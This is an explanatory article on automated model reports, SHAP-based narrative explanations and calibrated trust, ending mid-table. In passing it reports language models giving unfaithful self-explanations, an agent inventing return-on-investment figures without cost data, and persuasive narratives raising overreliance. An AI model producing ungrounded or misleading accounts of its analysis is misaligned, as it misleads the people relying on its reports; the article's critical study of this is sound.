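# Automated reports and narrative explanations for calibrating trust in machine-learning models

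## What model reports, explanations and calibrated trust are

A model report is a document that software assembles, wholly or partly, from the results of analysing a machine-learning model. People use these reports to justify decisions, share results and judge how far to trust the model. Recent reports often contain narrative explanations, in which a language model explains in connected prose why another model gave a particular output. The subject draws on explainable AI, which develops methods for showing how models reach their outputs, and on human factors research, which was studying people's trust in autopilots and factory controllers long before language models could write reports.

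### Predictive models and the need to explain them

A predictive model uses facts about a case, called features, to estimate something not yet known. A learning algorithm fits the rule for making these estimates to past cases. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on 140 weeks of electricity records from a house near Paris. It forecasts the coming week's consumption from nine features: consumption in each of the previous seven weeks, the week of the year and the number of public holidays. On 60 later weeks, its forecasts were off by 20.55 kilowatt-hours (kWh) on average, and individual errors ranged from 0.3% to 80.2%.

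That model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, so nobody could find out why next week's figure is high by reading them. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observe that a simple model is its own best explanation, while a large collection of trees or a deep neural network needs a second, simpler model that approximates it. They build this second model with a method called SHAP.

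### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP is a feature attribution method: it gives each feature a number for how far that feature moved one particular prediction up or down. The count starts from a base value, the prediction to expect from the model before any feature is known. The prediction then equals the base value plus one contribution per feature. In symbols, for a model f, a case x and m features:

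f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

Here φ₀ is the base value and φᵢ is the contribution of feature i. An invented forecast of one household's electricity use for the third week of the year looks like this:

| Item | Value in this case | Contribution (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | | 170 |
| Last week's use | 210 kWh | +22 |
| Week of the year | 3 | +9 |
| Public holidays | 1 | −6 |
| Forecast | | 195 |

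To arrive at a figure such as +22, SHAP reveals the features one at a time and records how much the expected prediction changes at each step. The size of a step can depend on the order. Suppose that revealing last week's use before the week of the year lifts the expected forecast by 24 kWh, but that revealing it afterwards lifts it by only 20, because a heavy previous week and a January date are both signs of cold weather and partly repeat each other. Three features allow six orders. Last week's use precedes the week of the year in three of them and follows it in the other three, so its average step is 22. The general formula is:

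φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected prediction given only those features. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only this way of dividing up the prediction has three properties at once: the contributions add up to the model's output ("local accuracy"), a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's contribution never shrinks when its effect within the model grows. The name "local accuracy" is misleading because it refers to agreement with the model, not to whether the model is right. The contributions in the table add up to 195 kWh whether the household later uses 195 kWh or 240 kWh. In a real example from the house near Paris, the base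 value of 177.37 kWh and the nine contributions add up to the forecast of 175.44 kWh for one week in November 2009, but the house used 208.20 kWh.

The attribution table can also misrepresent the model. Exact calculation takes a lot of computation for many models, and common shortcuts assume that the features vary independently, which is not true of last week's use and the time of year. A text that is faithful to the table may therefore not be fully faithful to the model.

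### What a report adds to a chart

A bar chart of these numbers would explain the forecast to someone who can read SHAP charts. A report's designer also has to decide which numbers to include, how to order and word them, and who the report is for. If the report includes only the two largest contributions, the reader sees 170 + 22 + 9 = 201.

*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) distinguishes descriptions, which list features and scores in sentences, from narratives, which connect them. Its example is a loan applicant whom a model rates a good credit risk. The description gives the credit amount a contribution of +0.13 and the applicant's age one of −0.12, but readers must work out that positive values point towards bad risk. The narrative explains that the request for 3,632 euros counts against the applicant, but that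 age, tenancy and some smaller factors outweigh it. It also describes the model as considering the credit amount first and age afterwards. Nothing in the attribution table corresponds to that sequence, because SHAP averages over all feature orders.

Sources disagree about causal wording. Cedro and Martens count cause-and-effect links among the defining properties of a narrative, and *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) also includes them in its definition. Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, list the confusion of attribution with causation among the main risks of generated text. The two positions are compatible if the writer makes causal claims only about the model's output. For example, the writer could say "Heavy use last week raised the forecast", which describes the model, but not "Heavy use last week will raise this week's use", which is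 a claim about the house that SHAP gives no evidence for.

XstrAI, a system by Musicco and colleagues, writes separate texts for patients, clinicians and data scientists about the same diabetes or stroke prediction. A fixed record holds the prediction and its SHAP values, and language models choose the order, detail, tone and cautions for each audience. One draft for patients was based on correct numbers but had a misleading heading. The heading presented all the leading features as reasons for the positive result, although hypertension and gender had pushed the prediction the other way.

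### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose terms much of the later work uses, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour. In the electricity example, a questionnaire item such as "I trust this model" measures the householder's trust, and whether they budget for 195 kWh measures their reliance.

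Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point to the opposite case, people who don't much trust a system but have to rely on it.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trust can exceed the system's capability, as it did on the cruise ship Royal Majesty. The crew failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Trust can also fall short, as in paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits. Lee and See add that trust should change as the situation changes and should have good resolution, meaning that it closely follows differences in capability. A householder who is 80% confident in every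 forecast from a model that is right 80% of the time is calibrated overall, but her trust has poor resolution because she can't tell which weeks' forecasts to doubt.

For single outputs, the corresponding terms describe what people do. Overreliance is following a wrong output, underreliance is rejecting a correct one, and appropriate reliance is following correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies with human participants and stress that neither trust ratings nor agreement with the model can establish appropriate reliance. Someone who accepts every output from an accurate model will agree with it and perform well without ever distinguishing correct outputs from wrong ones.

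### When more trust is an improvement

Suppose a householder receives 100 forecasts and counts one as correct if actual use falls within 20 kWh of it. The householder accepts 60% of the forecasts, with no sense of which are correct. A persuasive report then raises this to 90%, again for correct and wrong forecasts alike. The effect depends on the model:

| Correct forecasts out of 100 | Share accepted | Overreliance (wrong, accepted) | Under-reliance (correct, rejected) | Appropriate decisions |
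|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60% | 6 | 36 | 58 |
| 90 | 90% | 9 | 9 | 82 |
| 40 | 60% | 36 | 16 | 48 |
| 40 | 90% | 54 | 4 | 42 |

The extra trust helps with the good model but does harm with the poor one. A different report on the poor model could help the householder recognise bad weeks. The householder might then accept 36 of the 40 correct forecasts and only 6 of the 60 wrong ones, giving 90 appropriate decisions with 42 acceptances, fewer than with no report. The gain comes entirely from discrimination, the ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones. A trust questionnaire might well record it as a decline.

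In *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2022) draw on 200 papers about visualisation. They adopt Lee and See's definition of trust but use "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably. They do ask how to keep analysts from being deceived by false results. But if the goal is to enhance trust, a chart that rightly lowers people's trust in a bad model is hard to count as a success.

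### Justifying, communicating and calibrating

In *explAIner*, a framework for exploring and refining models, Spinner, Schlegel and colleagues (2019) use reporting to justify the user's decisions, communicate results and help calibrate trust. They present these purposes as compatible, which they sometimes are, but each requires different material.

A justification gives reasons in favor of a choice. For the 195 kWh forecast, those reasons might be last week's heavy use and the January date. A reader trying to calibrate trust needs to know how large the model's errors usually are, how accurate it was in earlier holiday weeks, and whether the training data included inputs like this week's. Lee and See distinguish information about a system's process (how it works) from information about its performance (how well it has done). SHAP values are process information. A report that contains only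 SHAP values can make a forecast look reasonable without giving the reader grounds for believing it.

Clear communication can also interfere with calibration. For the November week near Paris, the language model that Lukassen and colleagues used wrote a short, plain text advising that the reader "can reasonably trust the prediction" within a margin of 25 kWh. Actual use was almost 33 kWh above the forecast. The margin apparently came from the forecasting model's root-mean-square error of 25.03 kWh, which is a typical error rather than a maximum. If the errors followed a bell curve, about one week in three would fall outside the margin. The advice on confidence also included nothing specific to that week.

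Experimental evidence suggests that the conflict occurs in practice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether students would pass a course or whether a person's income exceeded a threshold. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, an older language model, and some also saw narrative explanations. The narratives led people to follow both correct and incorrect predictions more often, but did not measurably change the accuracy of their decisions. A narrative with that effect may help someone who wants a decision accepted, but it does not improve calibration.

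### Text about another model and a model's account of itself

The participants in that experiment read GPT-4o's explanations of its own predictions. In the electricity example, one program makes the forecast and another writes about it, so an auditor can compare the numbers in the text with the attribution table, and can test the table by changing inputs and rerunning the forecaster. A language model's account of its own answer comes with no such table. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers judge faithfulness by proxies that rest on different assumptions.

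*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons to doubt such self-explanations. The language model generates the explanation in the same way as the answer, without access to any record of how it reached that answer. Asking for an explanation can itself change the answer. Language models also tend to produce coherent, agreeable text even when they are wrong. The paper treats using a language model to put another method's output into words as a separate use with its own hazards, mainly over-interpretation, omission and invented causes.

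Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found more support for self-explanations. They showed a predictor model another language model's answer to a question, with or without that model's explanation, and asked it to predict the other model's answer to a similar question. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the explanations removed a net 11 to 37% of the prediction errors. They also helped more than explanations from outside models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. However, 5 to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

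These percentages don't apply to a language model describing a SHAP table. The language model has no inside knowledge of the forecaster, so it lacks the advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for self-explanation, but its description can be checked against the table, a check that self-explanations lack. Findings about readers are more likely to apply, because a fluent paragraph looks much the same whichever process produced it. They still need some care, because a language model that answers wrongly may argue for its wrong answer, whereas a text about a bad forecast can describe every attribution correctly and mislead only through the confidence it gives the reader.

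## Recording an analysis and assembling a report from it

Anyone writing a report on a model must first analyse the model and keep the results. The explAIner framework, in which Spinner and colleagues proposed reporting as an aid to calibrating trust, covers this stage in detail. It consists of a general scheme for explanation workflows and a program that implements part of the scheme.

### Model states, explainers and transitions

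In explAIner, a model state is one configuration of a trained model, with particular values for its weights, so retraining produces a new state. An explainer applies an explanation method to one or more model states. It outputs either an explanation (such as a chart, a sentence or a simpler stand-in model) or a transition function, which turns one state into another (f: MSₓ → MSᵧ). For the electricity forecaster, one explainer might compute SHAP values for a single week, while another might propose retraining on an extra year of data.

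The paper sketches a workflow with five explainers. The first produces a chart of the original model, and the next proposes a change. Another compares the original with the changed version, and a fourth uses such comparisons to arrive at a final state. The last explainer generates a report from that final state and from quality measurements logged along the way. Eight mechanisms support the whole process:

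| Mechanism | What it does |
|---|---|
| Model quality monitoring | Tracks accuracy, bias and uncertainty across model states |
| Data shift scoring | Measures whether the data have changed |
| Search space exploration | Helps users find promising changes, for instance by previewing them |
| Comparative analytics | Compares model states and helps users select one |
| XAI strategies | Put explanations in a sensible order and can test whether the user has understood them |
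| Provenance tracking | Records the sequence of the user's decisions |
| Reporting and trust building | Helps users justify decisions and communicate results, possibly through storytelling |
| Knowledge generation | Lets users learn from the model and the model learn from users |

Quality monitoring and data shift scoring would provide the evidence about reliability that SHAP values do not. However, the working program implements only parts of the list, mainly user guidance, provenance tracking and reporting.

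### From a finding to an exported report

The program adds four tabs to TensorBoard, a dashboard for inspecting neural networks built with the TensorFlow library. Three are for understanding, diagnosing and refining a model, and the fourth is for reporting. To find out why a network misread an image, a user picks the image and an explainer in the diagnosis tab. The program loads the saved network, runs the explainer and shows the result on a card, next to a second card about how the explainer works and how to read its output. She can save the result with a note to the "provenance bar", which stays available across tabs and models. In the reporting tab, she arranges the saved cards, edits her notes and exports the sequence.

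The paper's own example uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A network has misclassified a seven, and the user saves five cards. Spinner's doctoral thesis, *Visual, Interactive Deep Model Debugging* (2024), gives each a caption:

1. A saliency map of the image before the change, which highlights the pixels that matter most to the output.
2. A second map of the same image from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that traces the output score back through the network to the pixels.
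3. The program's proposed refinement, which is to use convolutional layers. These look for the same small patterns all over an image.
4. The LRP map after the change.
5. The saliency map after the change.

According to Spinner and colleagues, the last two maps show a correct focus on the relevant features.

The five cards are weak evidence that the network improved. They all concern one image, and none gives either network's accuracy on a test set. Someone also had to judge by eye that the focus was correct. Adding convolutional layers changes the network's architecture, which by the paper's definition creates a different model rather than a new state of the old one. The cards don't show whether the new layers fixed the fault or whether retraining the old network from another random starting point would have worked as well.

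The program ran the explainers, drew the maps and suggested the refinement, using rules of thumb about the network's structure, the user's apparent task and earlier findings. But users decided which findings to save, what to write about them and how to order them. Spinner and colleagues note that the program could have tracked the exploration automatically, but they preferred to let users "directly filter important findings". Despite its name, the provenance bar therefore holds only the findings that users chose to keep.

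### How selection can mislead

Filtering keeps a report short, but it can remove what a reader needs to judge the findings that remain. Suppose a change to a network doesn't affect which pixels matter, but the new map for any given image has a 10% chance of happening to look better. If the images are independent, an analyst who checks 20 of them has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one apparent improvement. A report that showed only that image would look just like the report on the seven.

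The analyst may not intend to deceive anyone. Spinner and colleagues call model refinement a "garden of forking paths". They take the phrase from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, who used it for studies in which a series of reasonable-looking choices leads to a false finding without anyone deliberately searching the data for a result.

*X Hacking* (2024) shows how someone could deliberately cherry-pick a model with AutoML, software that trains and compares many models automatically. In its experiments, the software searched for accurate models without considering their explanations. The researchers took the most important feature in a baseline model as their target, then computed SHAP values for the other models to see whether any gave a different explanation. In one example, several models reversed the relationship between a feature's value and its SHAP contribution. A company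 could report whichever model made it look best. The SHAP chart could be faithful to that model, and the report would still mislead readers because it left out the alternatives. *X Hacking* also notes that the search may not find a suitable model in a reasonable time.

A complete provenance record would make such selection visible. For the misclassified seven, it would need to hold the following:

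| What a reader could check | What the record must contain |
|---|---|
| Whether the seven is typical | Every image the analyst examined, including those left out |
| Whether the maps belong to the network now in use | The model version and training data behind each card |
| Whether another method disagreed | Every explainer run, with its settings and output |
| Whether the change helped overall | Both networks' accuracy on the same test images |
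| Whether the analyst tried other changes | Abandoned refinements and the reasons for dropping them |

Few readers will read a log of several hundred steps, so a report could state the totals (for example, "20 images checked, 2 improved") and link to the full log. Even a complete log can't show that saliency maps or LRP are sound methods, and it includes only the tests that someone ran.

Storing a test with each explanation is one way to deal with the first limit. *From Features to Actions* (2026) proposes a "Minimal Explanation Packet" that contains an explanation, its context, and evidence from checking it. For a single prediction, the packet pairs an attribution with a test that alters the input.

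### What nine users thought

Spinner and colleagues tested the program with nine people in sessions of about an hour each. Two were novices who had never built a neural network, two were model users who analysed linguistic data, and five were developers. A member of the research team introduced the system to each participant and guided them through tasks on MNIST networks while the participant thought aloud. Interviews before and after each session covered participants' expectations and impressions.

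All nine participants liked the provenance and reporting feature and would use it to communicate results. Novices and model users mainly wanted reports to justify decisions, while developers wanted to exchange findings with colleagues. Participants also asked for better annotation tools, ways to group cards, and export as PDF or image files. One developer wanted to rerun saved explainers on a new model, which would make an old card a repeatable test.

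The participants had less confidence in what the cards would contain. The supplementary results from Spinner and colleagues list "Do not Trust Explainer Results" among the comments of six of the nine, including both novices and four of the five developers. Neither model user raised the point, but they may not have trusted the results either, since the comments came up in conversation rather than in answer to a standard question.

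The researchers thought more guidance could reduce this distrust, and they had already added descriptions and links to improve people's confidence in the explanations. But the participants may have been right to be wary. The researchers couldn't tell, because they didn't check the explainers against the networks or compare the results with each participant's trust. They also didn't measure whether a report helped anyone recognise a wrong prediction. The study supports the claim that people find reports useful for communication, but it doesn't test calibration. Spinner's thesis draws four lessons from the work, about integrating explanation methods, serving different users, improving diagnostic tools and allowing a more flexible workflow, and none concerns calibration.

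### The source of the calibration claim

Spinner and colleagues claim that reporting mechanisms "facilitate the calibration of trust", citing a 2018 workshop paper by Jentner, Sevastjanova and colleagues, *Minions, Sheep, and Fruits*. That paper proposes that modelling experts explain their methods to people from other fields through metaphorical narratives, which are simple stories whose vocabulary belongs to neither group.

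The sheep analogy comes from a project with criminal investigators, in which software placed similar cases near each other on a map and then coloured groups of neighbouring cases. The researchers explained this with a story about a shepherd who positions sheep in a field according to traits the user considers important. The shepherd then groups the sheep by where they stand, ignoring the traits, and gives each group a colour. The story avoids terms such as "dimensionality reduction" while showing that the software positions the cases and groups them in two separate steps.

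Jentner and colleagues connect these stories to trust through a diagram with two dimensions. One is how well users understand the method, and the other is how well its output matches their expectations:

| | Output doesn't match expectations | Output matches expectations |
|---|---|---|
| **User understands the method** | Trust is likely to be high, and the user looks for errors or revises expectations | "Calibrated trust" |
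| **User doesn't understand the method** | No trust, and the user gives up on the system | Possible trust, but the user is open to manipulation |

The lower-right cell is a useful warning that people may trust a system merely because it confirms what they already believe. But the upper-right cell doesn't fit the paper's definition of calibration, taken from Lee and See, which compares trust with what a system can do. An investigator who understands the clustering method well may still expect the wrong groups. If the software produces those groups, the diagram places the investigator's trust in the calibrated cell even though the output is wrong. Jentner and colleagues add that users in this cell should understand the system's limitations, which would help, but the diagram has no dimension for whether the output is correct.

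The evidence for the metaphors is four accounts from the researchers' own projects. After hearing about the sheep, the investigators used the tool "with much more confidence" and stopped asking for extra guidance. In another project, analysts of online forums heard a story about minions competing inside magic boxes, and then got results comparable to a machine-learning expert's. The second account concerns performance, but there was no comparison group without the story. Jentner and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare their metaphors with alternatives, and they didn't measure calibration. Their stories also explained how a method works in general, usually in conversation, whereas explAIner's reports are assembled from saved findings. Even a successful test of the metaphors would therefore provide little evidence about those reports.

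### Recording trust as well as findings

In *The Flow of Trust*, van den Elzen, Andrienko and colleagues (2023) propose a more direct approach, in which software lets users record what they trust or distrust and why. They argue that trust usually stays in people's heads, where nobody else can examine or act on it. Their framework covers five stages, which are the training data, model building, the finished model, its execution and its output. At each stage, someone examines the material and attaches their view as an annotation. Evidence for trust then passes forward to later users, and objections pass back to the people who can address them.

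They developed the idea after a project on flight scheduling went badly. Air traffic controllers can safely handle only so many flights an hour in each sector of airspace, and a model delayed flights to keep every sector within its limit. The developers explained the model with decision trees up to 35 levels deep, which the aviation users found incomprehensible. The users also couldn't check whether the delays were longer than necessary, or tell why the model had delayed one flight rather than another. The users decided they couldn't adopt the model, and their written and spoken comments were too general for the developers to act on.

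Under the framework, the developers would have given the users charts of delays and remaining overloads across many test cases. The users could have marked the flights they thought the model had delayed too long, and the developers could have shown whether shorter delays would overload a sector. This would improve on a sequence of explAIner cards because the report would start with performance across cases and a sceptical reader could respond with a specific objection.

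Van den Elzen and colleagues present the framework as a research agenda, and the improved version of the flight project is a reconstruction made afterward. Recording trust wouldn't calibrate it. In another of their examples, a factory worker uses a slider to report less trust in a fault detector after repeated false alarms. To learn whether that level of trust is justified, someone would have to record both the slider positions and the detector's error rate and compare them over time.

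### Agents that run the analysis and write it up

In explAIner, people chose the analyses and wrote the notes. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 give one or both jobs to agents, meaning language models that plan steps and call other software. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026), agents write and revise prose about existing explanation results but don't run the analysis. In *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (2026), a planner agent reads the user's request, determines whether it concerns a single case, a region of cases or the whole model, and starts the matching explainer. An interpreter agent then fills in a report template. If the planner can't determine a valid scope, the system defaults to the whole model. A user who asked about one case could therefore receive a report about the whole model, so the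 report needs to state its scope.

Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, gave an agent much more freedom. They trained a model to predict rice yields from 66 yearly records of 28 fields in Fukushima, Japan, and computed its SHAP values. Claude Sonnet 4, an older language model from Anthropic, received a SHAP summary chart and a list of variables and wrote advice for farmers. It then revised the advice over ten rounds. In each round, it reviewed the advice, decided which extra figures would help and wrote code to produce them. After the code ran on the farm data, the agent read the results and rewrote the advice. By the end, it had accumulated 93 figures.

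Twelve crop scientists rated every version on a seven-point scale without knowing which round it came from. The average rose from 3.68 for the first version to 4.91 after three rounds, then fell to 2.64 after ten. The early gains came largely from added detail. For example, the first version recommended shallow flooding in hot periods, while the third revision gave water depths in centimetres and a temperature at which to protect the crop. Later versions became longer and more abstract.

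They also became less grounded in the data. From the fourth round the agent calculated returns on investment, and later it added simulations of financial risk, although the data contained no costs or prices. The crop scientists' ratings for cost consideration still improved, peaking in rounds 7 and 8. The advice did address costs and budgets, as the criterion required, but the criterion didn't cover the source of the figures.

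Yamaguchi and colleagues archived the prompts, code, figures and advice from every round, so a reader who doubts a financial claim can trace it back and find that no economic data was used. The archive also shows that the best-rated advice was one of eleven versions. The agent would have been a poor judge of which version to choose. When 14 language models rated the same versions, the one that had written them was the worst at identifying the rounds the experts liked best. It came within one round of the experts' favourite on only one of eight measures, while the best model did so on seven. The ratings concern the quality of the advice, but no farmers tried it.

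*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) presents FAX, an agent that explains models that play Crafter, an open-world survival game, and tests its draft explanations before finishing them. Given a question such as why a model made a pickaxe instead of a sword, the agent plans what information it needs, runs SHAP and other tools, and drafts an answer. It then splits the draft into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones on the game-playing model. If the draft attributes the pickaxe to a priority on gathering iron, FAX can remove the iron-related features from the game state and run the model again. If the model still makes the pickaxe, the agent drops or rewrites the claim. It keeps a report of each claim with its original evidence, the test and the result.

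The researchers scored the explanations without human readers. A language model used each explanation to make five predictions about what the player would do in altered situations, and the researchers ran the player to check them. Across 41 scenarios, 46% of predictions from FAX's explanations were correct on average, compared with 17% for the same kind of agent without the testing step. Asking the agent to reflect on its draft without running tests resulted in 18%. The process used about 38,700 tokens (small units of text) per question with testing, compared with 14,900 without it.

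The advantage was less clear for tabular data, such as that used in loan and health predictions. The score measured how often an explanation correctly predicted whether a change to the input would raise or lower the output, so guessing would give 50%. FAX scored 70%, but a language model with no explanation tools scored 74%, probably because general knowledge about diabetes or credit often matches what such models learn. When the researchers removed each model's most important feature and retrained it, FAX scored 71% and the unaided language model scored lower. An agent's report on a familiar subject can therefore seem to be based on the model when it draws mostly on general knowledge.

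Agents can keep complete logs of an analysis without relying on anyone to choose what to save. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system in which agents form and test hypotheses about patterns inside a language model, and the system logs all prompts, measurements and interventions. Such logs soon become too long for most people to read. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) therefore adds a structured, step-by-step report between an agent's raw log and a short narrative for the user. An auditor can then check the narrative against the report and the report against the log.

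## Turning explanation output into written accounts

A program can turn a table of attributions into prose with a single request to a language model. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* describes the usual procedure. Software computes SHAP values for a prediction, ranks the features by the absolute size of their contributions, and puts the top ones into a prompt with some background. The language model then writes the narrative.

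### What goes into the prompt

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *From XAI to Stories*, print the full prompts from another study of the house near Paris. The main ingredients are:

| Ingredient | Content in the electricity prompt |
|---|---|
| Audience | A lay user with no background in statistics or machine learning |
| Purpose | Explain why the model produced the forecast and how much confidence it deserves |
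| Format | Up to six bullet points and 200 words, in plain language |
| Domain | Weekly electricity use of a French household, 2006 to 2010 |
| Prediction | The forecast in kWh |
| Past accuracy | Two measures of typical error, and R², the share of the variation that the model explains |
| Feature values | Use in the previous seven weeks, week of the year, number of public holidays |
| Attributions | The base value and each feature's contribution, largest first |

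Only the row on past accuracy concerns reliability, and its figures are the same every week. Some designs leave out even these figures. The basic prompt in *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) contains the SHAP values, a note on their format and a line on what the model predicts, so the language model has no information about how often the predictions are wrong. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) told the language model whether the prediction had turned out to be correct. They could do this because they used past cases, but the outcome is unknown when a real decision is pending.

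Ranking features by the absolute size of their contributions keeps the text short, but several small contributions can outweigh a large one. The sample prompt from Lukassen and colleagues has a base value of 152 kWh, a forecast of 175.44 kWh and contributions for five of the nine features. Those five add up to 5.35 kWh, so the other four would have to supply the remaining 18.09 kWh. The generated text describes last week's use as the "main driver" because it added about 12 kWh. It may be the largest single contribution, but most of the rise comes from weeks left out of the text.

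The sample also seems to be an illustration rather than a record of a real run. The prompt pairs a forecast of 175.4 kWh with week 42 and one public holiday, but the paper's list of test weeks shows that forecast for week 46, which has no holiday. The generated text repeats the prompt's figures correctly, so checking it against the prompt would not reveal the mismatch.

### A restatement and a story

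Take the invented household forecast of 195 kWh, with its base value of 170 kWh and three contributions. A plain restatement might read:

> The model forecasts 195 kWh for next week, starting from a base value of 170 kWh. Last week's use of 210 kWh adds 22 kWh, and the week of the year adds 9 kWh. One public holiday takes off 6 kWh.

A story might read as follows. The italics mark what the attribution table doesn't contain.

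> *Last week was bitterly cold and the family kept the heating on*, using 210 kWh. *The cold usually lasts through January, so* the model forecasts another week of heavy use. The public holiday lowers the forecast slightly, *because the family will want to get away for the day*, but not by enough to offset the other factors. The forecast is therefore 195 kWh.

| Addition | What kind of claim it is | What the table contains |
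|---|---|---|
| Cold weather and heating | A cause in the world | Last week's use, 210 kWh: +22 |
| Cold that lasts through January | General knowledge presented as the model's reason | Week 3: +9 |
| Wanting to get away | A motive | One public holiday: −6 |

The model has no data on the weather, the heating or the family's plans. Last week's heavy use might have come from house guests or an electric car. The remark that the holiday doesn't cancel the rest does follow from the numbers, since 6 is less than 31. A writer can therefore connect the features without inventing facts about them.

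The sample text from Lukassen and colleagues contains similar additions. It links the downward seasonal contribution to a lower need for heating or cooling in autumn. The public holiday raised the forecast, and the text suggests this is because people spend more time at home. In the invented case the holiday lowered the forecast, and people going out for the day would explain that just as well. When a writer can find a reason for either effect, that reason is not evidence that the model learned anything sensible about holidays.

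### Templates and small models

Before large language models, developers mostly wrote explanations by filling in sentence templates. *Making SHAP Rap* (Chromik, 2021) presents an interface for judging loan requests that shows a colour-coded table of SHAP values. When users point at a cell, a templated sentence appears. The interface also flags contributions that are very unusual for a given feature value, as a warning not to generalise from them. Sixteen people explored it for 10 to 15 minutes and then predicted the model's output for six requests. Six participants did worse than random guessing. Several liked the simple wording, but one asked for a summary of each request, which the isolated sentences didn't provide.

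Researchers later trained small language models such as T5 and BART to summarise explanation results. *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) describes this early work as strict summarising of the numbers. Large language models don't need special training for the task and can add general knowledge. The paper calls statements that draw on this knowledge "assumptions" when nobody can check them against the SHAP table.

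### XAIstories

Martens and colleagues call their method XAIstories. They gave GPT-4, an older language model, a description of the data, an explanation of SHAP and a table of feature values and contributions. They asked for a plausible, fluent story about why the model being explained could have made its prediction. The story had to cover only the most important features, run to eight sentences at most and end with a summary. A version of the prompt that Cedro and Martens print also tells the language model to suggest why each feature contributed as it did and to "introduce external knowledge", so these additions are part of the design.

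A second kind of XAIstory explains why a program misclassified an image. It starts from a counterfactual explanation, which here identifies a part of the image that changes the classification when blurred. In one case, the program misclassified a lighthouse as a missile, and blurring a cloud changed the classification. GPT-4 suggested that the cloud might resemble a missile's trail. The blurring test shows that the cloud affected the classification, but not that it did so because it looked like a trail.

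Martens and colleagues print the first story they obtained in each case rather than choosing the best, so their examples also show errors. In a story about a rejected loan application, the applicant lives in "their own house", although the table lists the applicant as renting.

### Explingo

Explingo has two components built on GPT-4o, a Narrator that writes the text and a Grader that scores it. A user writes about three to five sample narratives to set the system up for house prices, and the Narrator imitates their style. Zytek and colleagues created nine sets of examples, covering house prices, students' results, poisonous mushrooms and PDF files with malware.

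Some of the samples already claim more than the SHAP values show. One explains a prediction about a student partly by saying that "male students tend to be more likely to fail". A SHAP value for one student can't support a claim about male students in general, and a Narrator that copies the style of such samples may make similar claims.

The Grader scores four qualities:

- Accuracy is agreement with the SHAP explanation, scored 0 or 1.
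- Completeness is how much of the explanation the narrative covers, scored from 0 to 2.
- Fluency is how well the narrative matches the style of the user's samples.
- Conciseness depends on the number of words for the number of features.

The conciseness score comes from a word count. The Grader scores the text five times on each of the other criteria and takes the average. Early versions of the Grader marked accurate but incomplete narratives as inaccurate, and regularly missed errors where the number was right but the direction was reversed. Zytek and colleagues added instructions about both mistakes.

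The total is a weighted sum of the four scores, and the user can change the weights. If a narrative scores too low, the system can show the ordinary chart instead. This is a sensible safeguard, but depending on the weights and the threshold, a short and fluent text could pass with a zero for accuracy. A separate minimum for accuracy would be safer. The Grader also compares the text only with the explanation, so a faithful account of a wrong prediction gets full marks.

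### Scripted stories that withhold the model's details

Chao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning*, leave much less to the language model. They trained a model on 506 records of house values in areas of Boston and explained its predictions with a three-part script:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| And | The prediction and the user's question |
| But | The SHAP contributions that answer the question |
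| Therefore | The three most important features, followed by a conclusion |

Users can ask why the model didn't give a different result, or what would happen if certain features changed. To answer the second question, the program runs the model again with the new values. A template supplies nearly all the wording, and the language model writes only the conclusion.

The method also protects confidential information. Chao and colleagues treated the property tax rate as sensitive and added random noise to it before training the model. The template leaves out the model's parameters and code, and can replace the model's name with "BlackBox". They didn't test whether someone could work out the hidden details from a series of stories. The script has no place for the model's error rate, even though the user is supposed to judge from the story whether to trust the model. A company could publish an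 error rate without revealing how its model works.

Even a one-sentence conclusion can be wrong. In one example, the three largest contributions to a prediction, in thousands of dollars, were −1.77 for the number of rooms, +1.02 for the share of lower-status residents and +0.75 for the pupil–teacher ratio. These sum to zero, so any difference from the average prediction must have come from other features. Yet Llama 4's conclusion, in what appears to be the same case, was that the prediction was "higher than average due to significant contributions from" these three features.

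### What people said about the stories

Martens and colleagues ran four surveys, which measured different things:

| Participants | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
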